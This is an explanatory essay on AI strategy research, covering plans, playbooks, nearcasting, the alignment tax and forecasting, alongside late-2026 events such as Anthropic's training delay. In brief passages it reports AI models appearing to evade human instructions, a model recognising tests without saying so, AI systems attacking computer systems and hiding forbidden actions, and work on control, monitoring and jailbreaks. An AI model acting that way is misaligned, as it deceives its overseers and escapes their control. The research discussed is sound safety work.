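Stein-Perlman lists actions AI companies can take, and a similar list covers states. Companies can, among other things, merge, open up to an auditor, or promise to stop competing and help a rival. States can regulate or nationalise companies, fund research, share information and sign treaties. Several actions on the lists could lead to a slowdown, and each of these faces a different obstacle.

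A company can delay training a model without anyone else's permission. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which gave up time to competitors who were only a few months away. The delay is partial, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

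Companies can also delay together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Anthropic suggested a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without breaking the law, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said companies didn't need one to work together on safety. Both could be right about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing safety test results is probably easy to defend in court, while agreeing on when each company may start training its next model is probably much harder. A strategist could sort the possible terms of an agreement this way and take the doubtful ones to a competition lawyer.

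Governments could impose a slowdown by law. In September President Trump was calling AI companies' safety concerns a hoax and attacking their efforts to limit development, but less than three months later six companies had signed an accord with his administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance by the end of January. None of the milestones in that report limits how fast a company may improve its models. But auditors already in place could check such a limit later, which would remove one obstacle to agreeing on it.

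Stein-Perlman acknowledged that lists of this kind, which catalogue familiar actions, leave out really new ones. He also thought that people with an unusual ability should start from that ability. For example, a group trusted by officials in both Washington and Beijing might do better to ask what that trust makes possible than to rank every conceivable goal before looking for a use for its contacts.

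### Writing a plan or a playbook

A plan sets out what each actor should do and how to get them to do it. Stein-Perlman judges a plan by how much it would improve important decisions if someone tried to carry it out, not by how well things would go if everyone obeyed it. For example, a plan for every AI company to stop work tomorrow might look excellent if everyone obeyed, but achieve nothing when someone tried it.

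Few plans are as complete as MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It includes the full text of an agreement to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, with detailed commentary. MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It recommends the treaty anyway because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous. A reader who thinks that danger is small would reject the treaty because of these drawbacks.

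Writing a plan down lets people disagree with particular parts of it. In Plan A, the world's computing power keeps growing while governments hold back the discovery of better algorithms. One reader instead wanted tight limits on computing power and slower but continuing work on algorithms, and thought that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another thought Plan A did far too little to stop the spread of ideas. If someone published a sufficiently efficient algorithm, dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres would no longer help. This reader wanted legal penalties for sharing such research. Someone pointed out in reply that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Much of this dispute depends on how far algorithms can improve without large computers to test them on, which researchers could investigate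 without first agreeing about free speech. One participant guessed that about 90% of past progress had depended on scale.

A plan can fail because the world changes, so some strategists aim for a playbook, which matches each set of observations to a plan. Under a playbook for the slowdown, the companies might continue it as long as auditors confirm that everyone is keeping to the agreed training dates. If one company refuses an audit, the others could give it 30 days before they consider themselves released. If Chinese models come within three months of American ones, the companies could ask their government to prioritize an agreement with China. A playbook lets people decide these things before they are under pressure.

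In its November announcement, Anthropic gave a very short playbook: it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nobody outside the company can tell in advance what would count as satisfactory. A stricter playbook would name the tests and the required scores.

### Nearcasting

Every technique so far requires some picture of the world in which advanced AI arrives. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting" as a way to get one without first predicting the next few decades. The researcher assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, works out the best actions, and then asks how the real future is likely to differ and how the advice should change. The name comes from "nowcasting", in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today because that is easier than predicting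 the real winner.

Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that had good reason to believe it could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma could delay for 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor building it first. One option was to make deals with other companies, from sharing information to merging. If a rival owned part of Magma, it would profit from Magma's success and have less reason to race against it. Karnofsky expected these deals to become easier once Magma was clearly in the lead, because companies that disagree about who is winning will also disagree about the terms.

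The last step is to correct for differences between the imagined case and the situation in late 2026. If leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, any of them would lose its place by waiting as long as Magma could. That makes an agreement more valuable than in the imagined case, but also harder to reach, since no company is far enough ahead that the others would settle for a share in its success.

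Karnofsky argued that nearcasts are useful despite their artificial assumption. The assumption is most nearly true if transformative AI comes soon, which is also when people will have the least time to think once events begin. Strategists can also repeat the exercise every year or two and see how their advice changes, which gives them weak feedback in a field that has very little. He accepted that people reason badly about hypothetical futures, and expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. His own scenario was obviously strained, because a world that has hardly changed one year before transformative AI must then change more abruptly than he expected in reality. A reader also complained that the name gave nearcasting unearned credibility by its resemblance to nowcasting, whose practitioners have a record of success that nearcasters lack.

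### Choosing which futures to work on

A strategist cannot prepare equally for every future. Stein-Perlman first weights each possible world, such as one in which human-level AI appears around 2030, by its probability. He then adjusts the weights according to how much good the work could do in each world. Worlds that people can foresee and affect get more weight. So do worlds in which AI comes fairly soon, partly because fewer other people will have had time to influence them and partly because future researchers can deal with worlds in which it comes later.

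One adjustment has a formula. Let p be the chance of success in some world, so that the odds of success are p/(1 − p). Stein-Perlman supposes that each unit of effort adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. If x stands for the log-odds, then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the slope of this curve is dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The slope measures how tractable a world is, meaning how much a little extra effort raises the chance of success. Its maximum is 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing by that maximum gives 4p(1 − p), the world's tractability relative to one where success and failure are equally likely. The formula assumes that effort can change the odds. Amodei makes the same assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI and is not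 a matter of chance with fixed odds.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a world in which the companies compete so closely that the probability of success, p, is 0.5. Its relative tractability is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so its score is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of a safer world, where p is 0.95. Its relative tractability is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, so its score is 0.50 × 0.19 = 0.095. The first world deserves more attention although it is less likely.

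Calculating with odds gives the same result. If one project raises the odds of success by a tenth in the coin-toss world, they go from 1 to 1 up to 1.1 to 1, and the chance of success rises from 50% to about 52.4%. If a second project does the same in the safe world, the odds go from 19 to 1 up to 20.9 to 1, and the chance rises only from 95% to about 95.4%. After weighting by the probability of each world, the first project adds about 0.48 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the second about 0.22.

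The formula overstates tractability when somebody applies it to the average chance of success across worlds where that chance differs. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be very easy or very hard to align, and the chance of success is 99% if alignment is easy and 1% if it is hard. The average is 50%, for which the formula gives the highest possible relative tractability, 1. But in each world the relative tractability is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04, so the average tractability is also about 0.04. Using the average chance of success makes the work look about 25 times as useful as it is. In general, the error equals four times the variance of p, the chance of success, across the worlds, so it is zero only when p is the same in all of them.

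This mistake is easy to make because a strategist who says that AI has a 50% chance of going well is nearly always describing a mixture of possible worlds. The outcome could depend on what people do next, or it could be practically settled already, without the strategist knowing which way. An agreement to slow down would be very valuable in the first case but make little difference in the second. Even "AI arrives in 2030" probably covers some nearly hopeless worlds and some nearly safe ones, so Stein-Perlman doubted that the formula should treat it as a single world.

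He had other reservations about the formula. It treats possible worlds as separate, but work aimed at AI arriving in 2030 would help almost as much if AI arrived in 2031. He also suspected that the true curve has heavier tails than the logistic one, which would make extreme worlds even harder to influence. With a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the relative tractability of the 95% world would be about 0.02 instead of 0.19. The formula is therefore more useful as a reason to avoid working on nearly settled worlds than as a source of exact scores.

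### A plan from 2024, checked in 2026

Strategists rarely get to compare a whole plan with what happened, partly because complete plans are scarce. One newcomer asked around 30 people working on AI what the overall plan was and found no consensus. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, is an exception. It describes the plan for "victory" as its author had understood it in mid-2024, then reviews what had become of that plan by April 2026.

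The plan had three steps. The first was to gain time, mainly through responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises in advance to hold back if its models become dangerously capable before it has adequate safeguards. These policies are playbooks in the sense above. A less attractive way to gain time was for a careful company to get many months ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. The second step was to build AI that could do useful research, and to control it well enough to get that research from it. The control methods only had to work on models that could double or triple researchers' productivity, not on superintelligence. The third step was to use this help to develop technical and political solutions for what came next. This step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

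The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for promises that would take effect once the danger was plain. It also assumed that people had too little time to solve alignment without AI's help, and that fairly weak AI systems could provide that help as long as people could specify the problems clearly enough. Supporters of the plan invested heavily in Anthropic, trained people to test models for dangerous abilities, and developed control methods for existing systems. They also explored approaches on which AI might later do most of the work, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

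By the author's account, people largely did what the plan required, but parts of it still failed. The second post of *Have we already lost?* criticises the scaling policies most strongly, which its author had helped to devise. Most companies that copied Anthropic's policy wrote weaker versions, many of which never mentioned withdrawing a model from use. Anthropic then loosened its own policy considerably. AI also progressed so quickly that almost complete automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility, which left less time for everything else. The more ambitious research programmes had not produced major results. The American government opposed much of what the plan required, both at home and abroad.

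Meanwhile, Anthropic had come to employ most of the talent in AI safety, weighted by skill, and the author thought the community no longer existed independently of it. One commenter called this an exaggeration because many safety organisations are not part of Anthropic. Another reader said the strategy described was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and that other groups had deliberately worked on alternatives. If so, its failures are evidence against the strategy of one influential circle, not of the whole community.

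*Have we already lost?* (2026) still concludes that the answer is no. Some of the reasons in its third post are old: hardly anyone building AI wants to die because of it, the American public distrusts the technology, and most government safety institutes and company safety teams have survived. One new reason is that Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power, so plans that depended on a careful company being in the lead looked more plausible. The other is that improvised methods of alignment and control had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. According to the post, nobody had yet seen models pursue coherent goals of their own or deliberately sabotage an AI company's work.

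This review is useful, but it is a weak test of the plan. The author wrote the posts very quickly and reconstructed the plan two years later, so it may look neater in hindsight than it was. Nobody had said in 2024 what would count as failure. Listing the assumptions still helps, because it shows where the plan went wrong. The scaling policies failed because companies would not make firm commitments, while the bet on imperfect control methods did comparatively well.

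Events since April have complicated both verdicts. By November, according to WPXI, examples of AI models that appeared to evade human instructions had increased the pressure on the industry to slow down. Those examples make the control methods look less reassuring than they did in the spring. Anthropic's six-week delay, on the other hand, provided a little of the time that the first step was supposed to create. The planners of 2024 wanted test results to trigger a halt automatically, but Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had simply decided to hold itself to a higher standard.

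## How strategy differs from technical safety research

Strategists try to inform decisions like Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, but most of the work that the delay allows time for is technical. A strategist could recommend this work without having the skills to do it. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is improving the data and practice tasks it uses to train its models, and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Staff also check how each major new algorithm would affect safety and monitoring before they build it into a model.

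Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, uses the usual definition of technical safety as work to prevent large unintended harm. It leaves out strategy, policy and general tests of what models can do. It also leaves out misuse, which is consistent with the definition because a terrorist who gets an AI to design a virus intends the harm.

### The two kinds of work compared

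| | Technical safety research | Strategy research |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make AI systems behave safely, or catch them when they don't | Find out which actions would make AI go better |
| Object of study | Models, training methods, monitors | Companies, states and the actions open to them |
| Method | Experiments, engineering, mathematics | Threat models, scenarios, comparison of plans |
| Feedback | Often quick, from a test that can fail | Slow, and hard to separate from other causes |
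| Output | A method, tool, measurement or theorem | A goal, a plan or advice |
| Typical user | Engineers who train and run models | Executives, officials, funders, and researchers choosing a topic |

The biggest difference in daily work is probably feedback. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted to read what a language model is computing, which the model represents only as long lists of numbers. They trained one copy of the model to describe a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is far from the original, the description has left something out, and further training reduces the gap. They could therefore see throughout the project whether they were making progress. A close match doesn't prove that a description is true, because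 the training doesn't reward truth directly, so they checked their findings with other methods.

Technical safety researchers can often test a method and score the result, but a strategist who recommends putting independent evaluators inside AI companies gets no such score. Five years without a disaster wouldn't show that the recommendation worked, because there might have been no disaster even without the evaluators.

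Some technical researchers have little more evidence than strategy researchers do. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) describes his work on the safety of AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does. He finds neuroscience much easier than alignment, partly because neuroscientists have plenty of experimental results, while he has hardly any about an AI that nobody has built yet.

Outputs are also harder to compare than the table suggests. Dafoe argued in 2020 that people tend to value research for its written answers, which suits a project like vaccine development, where everybody knows what the product should do. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from other things, such as training experts whom decision-makers will trust in a crisis. He thought the same was true of technical safety, though less strongly. A funder who compared only papers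 would therefore undervalue both fields, and would undervalue strategy more.

Technical research also rests on strategic assumptions. Arb Research gives a "theory of change", an account of why the work might help, for many of the research programmes it lists. The largest programme, which occupies more than 500 people by Arb's rough estimate, adjusts models by rewarding better outputs. Its theory of change assumes, among other things, that AI will develop fairly smoothly and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. Researchers on AI control assume instead that early powerful systems may be trying to get around their developers' safety measures. Experiments on current models cannot settle which assumption will hold for the models of 2030, so a funder or graduate student choosing between the two programmes has to make a strategic judgement.

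### What each supplies to the other

Technical researchers give strategists material for threat models and facts about what people can build or measure. These facts can undermine a proposal that looks simple. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a common speed limit for the AI industry, to guard against AI systems improving themselves unmonitored. The limit would depend on pretraining loss, a model's text-prediction error after the first and largest phase of its training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who co-wrote the scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December by publishing loss curves for successive Claude models, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

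Kaplan's objection was that companies now improve models greatly after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss at all. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with an index of their overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
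|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It might also have made models less safe, because companies that could not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn points in unintended ways. A law that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would also fall short, because it would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

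Kaplan is not a neutral judge, because his own company would have to obey any such limit, but his figures make a single threshold on loss hard to defend. His proposal keeps Pachocki's aim but replaces the single threshold with several checks used together, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at each company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

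Strategists can in turn tell technical researchers which results matter, by when, and who needs them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of this kind. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all of them combined, in tests of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, by 1 January 2027. The company expected that it might one day face more sophisticated attackers, including teams backed by states. It had only moderate confidence of success, but engineers finished an automated system on 6 October. The project took strategic judgement to choose which attackers to prepare for and by what date, and engineering to automate the search.

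### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one with similar abilities. Developers might pay it in money, delay, computing power or lost performance. Stein-Perlman observed that if success means getting AI systems aligned, it comes down to whether developers pay this tax. If T is the tax and W is the most that a developer would pay, success requires

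T ≤ W.

Technical researchers mainly try to lower T, while strategists look for ways to raise W. If several developers could each build a dangerous system, the condition has to hold for all of them.

Suppose safety adds eight months to a project. Company A would accept a delay of up to nine months, company B five and company C two, so only A builds safely. Technical researchers then find a method that cuts the delay to four months. B adopts it as well, but C still doesn't. Reaching C by technical work alone would mean halving the delay again. A strategist would look for a way to make C willing to wait two more months, such as a new law, pressure from its insurers, or a believable promise from A and B to wait too. The four-month method isn't enough by itself, even though the three companies would accept a delay of more than five months on average, because the least willing company can still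 cause a disaster.

Technical researchers can also raise W. An executive who sees a model sabotage its own monitor in a lab test may become willing to wait longer. Strategists can lower T as well, for example by finding a lawful way for companies to share safety methods so that each doesn't have to invent its own.

How much AI companies actually give up for safety is hard to measure. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, collects some evidence. In October 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. But its shares rose by about 7% on the morning that news broke of a six-week delay, and the post concluded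 that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The rise is weak evidence for that conclusion because, as the post also noted, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Amodei wrote in November that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. These are two ways to raise W. To make developers willing, Anthropic relies partly on competition for staff. When recruits tell Amodei that they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to become more interested in it.

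The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this mechanism but warns that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters in recruitment. A more serious objection in the same essay is that Anthropic draws other companies into the race for superintelligence by competing at the front of it. A company that feels more pressure from its rivals will probably accept less delay, so the same strategy could raise W in one way and lower it in another.

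Market forces may not help much with T either. Customers want AI that follows instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment research. But Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever feel immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind. If he is right, someone else will have to pay for that research or require companies to do it.

Stein-Perlman's condition also has limits. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, no amount of extra money or effort is enough, and the only safe choice is not to build it. The condition also applies only if success means alignment. Most strategists want to prevent a group from seizing power with the help of perfectly obedient AI too, and that isn't an alignment problem, because the AI does what the group wants.

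### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe pointed out in 2020 that technical safety and the management of competition can sometimes replace each other and sometimes make each other more useful. They are substitutes when progress on one reduces the need for the other. Company B, for instance, would accept five months of delay, but safety took eight. Either a technical advance that cut the delay to five months or an agreement that made B willing to wait eight would have been enough.

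Dafoe's example of complements was verification, or ways to check what AI developers are doing. Governments hesitate to sign a treaty if they cannot tell whether the other side is cheating, so a technical advance in verification could make international agreement easier, but it would be of little use without an agreement to verify. He added that a better understanding of the dangers of competition could help safety researchers decide what to work on.

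Which case applies affects how a funder should react to good news. Let p be the chance that researchers find a good safety method in time, and q the chance that companies and governments bring competition under control. Assume that the two are independent. If either is enough, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and an extra point of p adds 1 − q points. If both are necessary, the chance is pq, and an extra point of p adds q points. Suppose a technical project would raise p by ten percentage points:

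| Chance of controlling competition (q) | Gain if either is enough | Gain if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 2 points |
| 80% | 2 points | 8 points |

If governments start to cooperate and q rises from 20% to 80%, the value of the technical project falls to a quarter of what it was if governance and technical safety are substitutes, and quadruples if they are complements. A funder who says "governance is going well, so we can spend less on technical safety" is assuming that they are substitutes.

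The right balance also depends on how one expects AI to do harm. Someone who fears a single system that rapidly improves itself and escapes control has reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and on their safety expertise. But Dafoe also described risks with no single culprit. AI could make it cheaper for a dictatorship to watch its citizens, or destabilize nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the other's submarines. Better alignment would do little to reduce either risk, and people working on them need to know a great deal about politics and military affairs.

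### Capability tests and treaty verification

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a specific, serious harm, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a pathogen. Designing one is technical work, because it requires writing realistic tasks, measuring how well people do without the model, and making sure the tests bring out the model's full ability. But the result only describes the model and doesn't make it safer. Arb Research leaves general capability tests out of its review, though it includes a Google DeepMind evaluation of whether models can act stealthily and understand their own situation. Whether such tests count as technical safety research therefore depends partly on which capability they measure.

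Tests of AI models matter to strategists when a decision depends on the result. Mathur reports that under legislation Amodei proposes, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model if tests showed an unacceptable risk. Without a consequence like this, a test may change nothing. thezvi points out that the major companies already test their models before release and doubts that tests and audits have any force on their own. Someone has to decide which results are unacceptable and what should happen after one, and that takes more than skill at writing tests.

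The people who make that decision still need technical advice, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to examine the model's internal activity and found cases where it had apparently recognised a test but did not say so in its answer. A legal threshold based only on visible behaviour could be misleading in such cases.

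Verification technology is harder to classify. Many researchers count it as technical AI governance, meaning technical work that helps people govern AI. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay. Outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see when training begins. Engineers might solve this with a device that records when thousands of chips in a data centre work together on one task and shows inspectors the record without revealing the company's methods. Building it would require expertise in hardware and security, but the device would not alter any AI system and would be useful only to people with an agreement to enforce.

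Under the rule in the definitions section, research is strategy if a different answer would change a particular decision about making AI go better. An engineer is doing strategy by technical means when she studies how large a training run could escape inspection so that a government can decide whether a treaty is worth negotiating. Another engineer who designs a tamper-proof seal for a treaty that governments have already signed is not doing strategy, even though the two may work in the same laboratory and publish in the same journal.

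Strategists and engineers also need to agree on what is worth verifying. Kaplan's figures imply that inspectors with a complete and accurate record of every company's pretraining would still miss many of the gains from reinforcement learning.

### How interpretability teams chose their agendas

Technical teams make strategic choices when they decide what to study. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, and has started new work on how models think, at several levels of detail.

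One reason for the change was the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers often monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, so this can make monitoring harder. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, developers will need monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

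The choice of agenda was strategic because it depended on when the danger would become serious and who would need the results, but the measurements behind it were technical. Measuring how much a model's written reasoning reveals is both technical research and strategy for a team that would choose a different agenda if that reasoning were still easy to monitor.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that people must solve for advanced AI to go well. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's study of a Claude model's awareness of tests had influenced him. The team also chooses problems by comparative advantage, favouring those where it can add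 most compared with other groups. This requires knowing what other groups are good at, which the team cannot learn from studying neural networks.

By contrast, Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that whole networks may be much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Researchers had often cited a neuron that responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata thinks this neuron detects pointed things. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

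Nanda is not convinced that this gives a complete picture. When a neuron that usually detects pointed objects fires together with another neuron, it could play a different part, even in a harmful plan. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but according to Hindustan Times, it is too early to tell whether his approach will work on the most advanced models. If it does, complete understanding may be achievable within 18 months, and the case for giving it a lower priority becomes much weaker. Investigators would still have to explain past incidents.

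### Who should do the strategic thinking

Both interpretability teams set their own priorities, but some people would leave more of that work to specialists. One map of the AI safety community divides it into four overlapping groups: strategy, governance, technical work and movement building, which includes recruitment and support. Technical researchers might ask how to make models easier to interpret. Governance researchers would ask which interpretability rules suit a particular setting, and strategists would ask how best to divide the money for interpretability. The map compares strategists to the executive branch of a government and technical researchers to its cybersecurity agency.

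A reader asked whether the other groups should defer to strategists. The map's creator thought that went too far, but expected many of those groups to welcome advice on questions such as where competing plans disagree. He expected to rely on such advice himself, much as a recruiter for a technology company asks what staff the company needs without studying the whole business. Another reader saw no benefit in separating strategy from governance, because people in governance already thought about overall strategy as well as details. The creator replied that he was describing how people worked, not recommending it.

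The best argument for specialists is that strategy takes time that technical researchers rarely have. When asked which questions outside alignment deserved more work, a prominent alignment researcher said that too few people were doing futurism and that more of it could have a large effect if it was careful and convincing. He also recommended work on ways to monitor and enforce agreements about AI, but said he had no detailed views on that field.

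Byrnes does much of the strategic work himself. He expects language models to stop improving before they could run the world without people, and brain-like AI to overtake them eventually. In 2025, before concentrating on alignment, he tried to work out why so many of his colleagues were more optimistic than he was, including some who gave humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence. He wrote one essay on how suddenly powerful AI might arrive and another on why alignment is hard. He needed to address these questions because his main project is to design a reward function, the part of a learning system that scores its behaviour, for brain-like AI. That project would make much less sense if he expected the danger to come from language models.

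Another technical researcher answers a similar question differently. *My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the first AI able to take control will most likely be a language model with added systems for continuous learning and for directing its own work. A strategist could not choose between these views without understanding how the systems learn. No one has to choose yet, though, and Byrnes recommends that different researchers prepare for different kinds of AI because nobody knows which will come first.

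His review also shows a drawback of working alone. Byrnes planned a third essay, about a world with several competing powerful AIs, but ended up with many notes and "much lingering confusion". He dropped the subject, partly because he had come to expect a single dominant AI. But whether there will be one powerful AI or several matters to one of his own two alignment plans, which would give AI something like human social instincts. His biggest worry about that plan is that such instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power.

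Byrnes adds that almost everyone working towards safe AI, himself included, thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make matters worse if they succeeded. Technical researchers have to examine the assumptions behind their own projects, because few other people know enough to do it. Strategy specialists can add most on questions that many projects share and no single researcher has time to answer, such as what would happen if several powerful AIs competed.

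## How strategy differs from forecasting

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues remarked in *AI 2040* (2026) that their group, the AI Futures Project, had now tried both forecasting and planning. Their forecast, *AI 2027*, was a 2025 scenario in which a race to build superhuman AI ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Their plan, Plan A, delays superintelligence until 2040.

A strategist recommends what somebody should do, and succeeds if the recommendation leads to a better decision. A forecast of what will happen, whether a probability, a date or a range, is judged by its accuracy instead. The two standards differ even if forecasting is counted as part of strategy.

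*AI 2027* contained enough numbers to be checked against events. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Nobody can grade Plan A this way. If governments ignore it, the 2030s will look nothing like its scenario, but it may still have been good advice. The forecasting company Preseen does publish odds on which plan from the Plan A report will most closely resemble the actual outcome (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), but the plan that comes closest could easily be a bad one.

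### Scoring a forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, found that many were too vague to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the invented example of an expert who warns that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis" without saying what counts as a crisis or by when it would have to happen. To fix this, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited.

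Once the result is known, anyone can work out a score. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is

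q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (p − q)² term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the average score worse. Forecasters also gain little by playing safe. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is never misleading but averages a score of 0.21. A colleague who can often tell the wet days from the dry ones will score much better.

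Forecasters can also be ranked by their scores, while strategists have no comparable ranking. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck, compared with about 20 a year earlier.

Some important forecasts are also hard to score. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that AI will kill everyone. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also forecasts smaller disasters caused by AI, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe these smaller disasters, which may hold clues to the larger risks. The project's AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

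When a milestone is vague, a panel can judge whether it has been reached. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at a reasonable price. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80%, and a median date of 2050 if it happens.

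### What a better forecast is worth

A more accurate forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact first.

A funder has enough money for either a slow training programme, which would produce excellent experts in several years, or policy work that starts immediately. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that timelines are short, in which case the trainees would qualify too late to help. The scores below represent the good each project would do.

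| Project | Short timelines (60%) | Long timelines (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow training | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Immediate policy work | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

Policy work has the higher expected score, at 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for training. Suppose a perfect forecaster could tell the funder whether timelines are short or long before the funder chooses. The funder would pick policy work if timelines were short, scoring 6, and training if they were long, scoring 10, for an expected score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. Perfect foresight would therefore raise the expected score by 7.6 − 5.2 = 2.4, and no forecast about timelines can be worth more than that to this funder.

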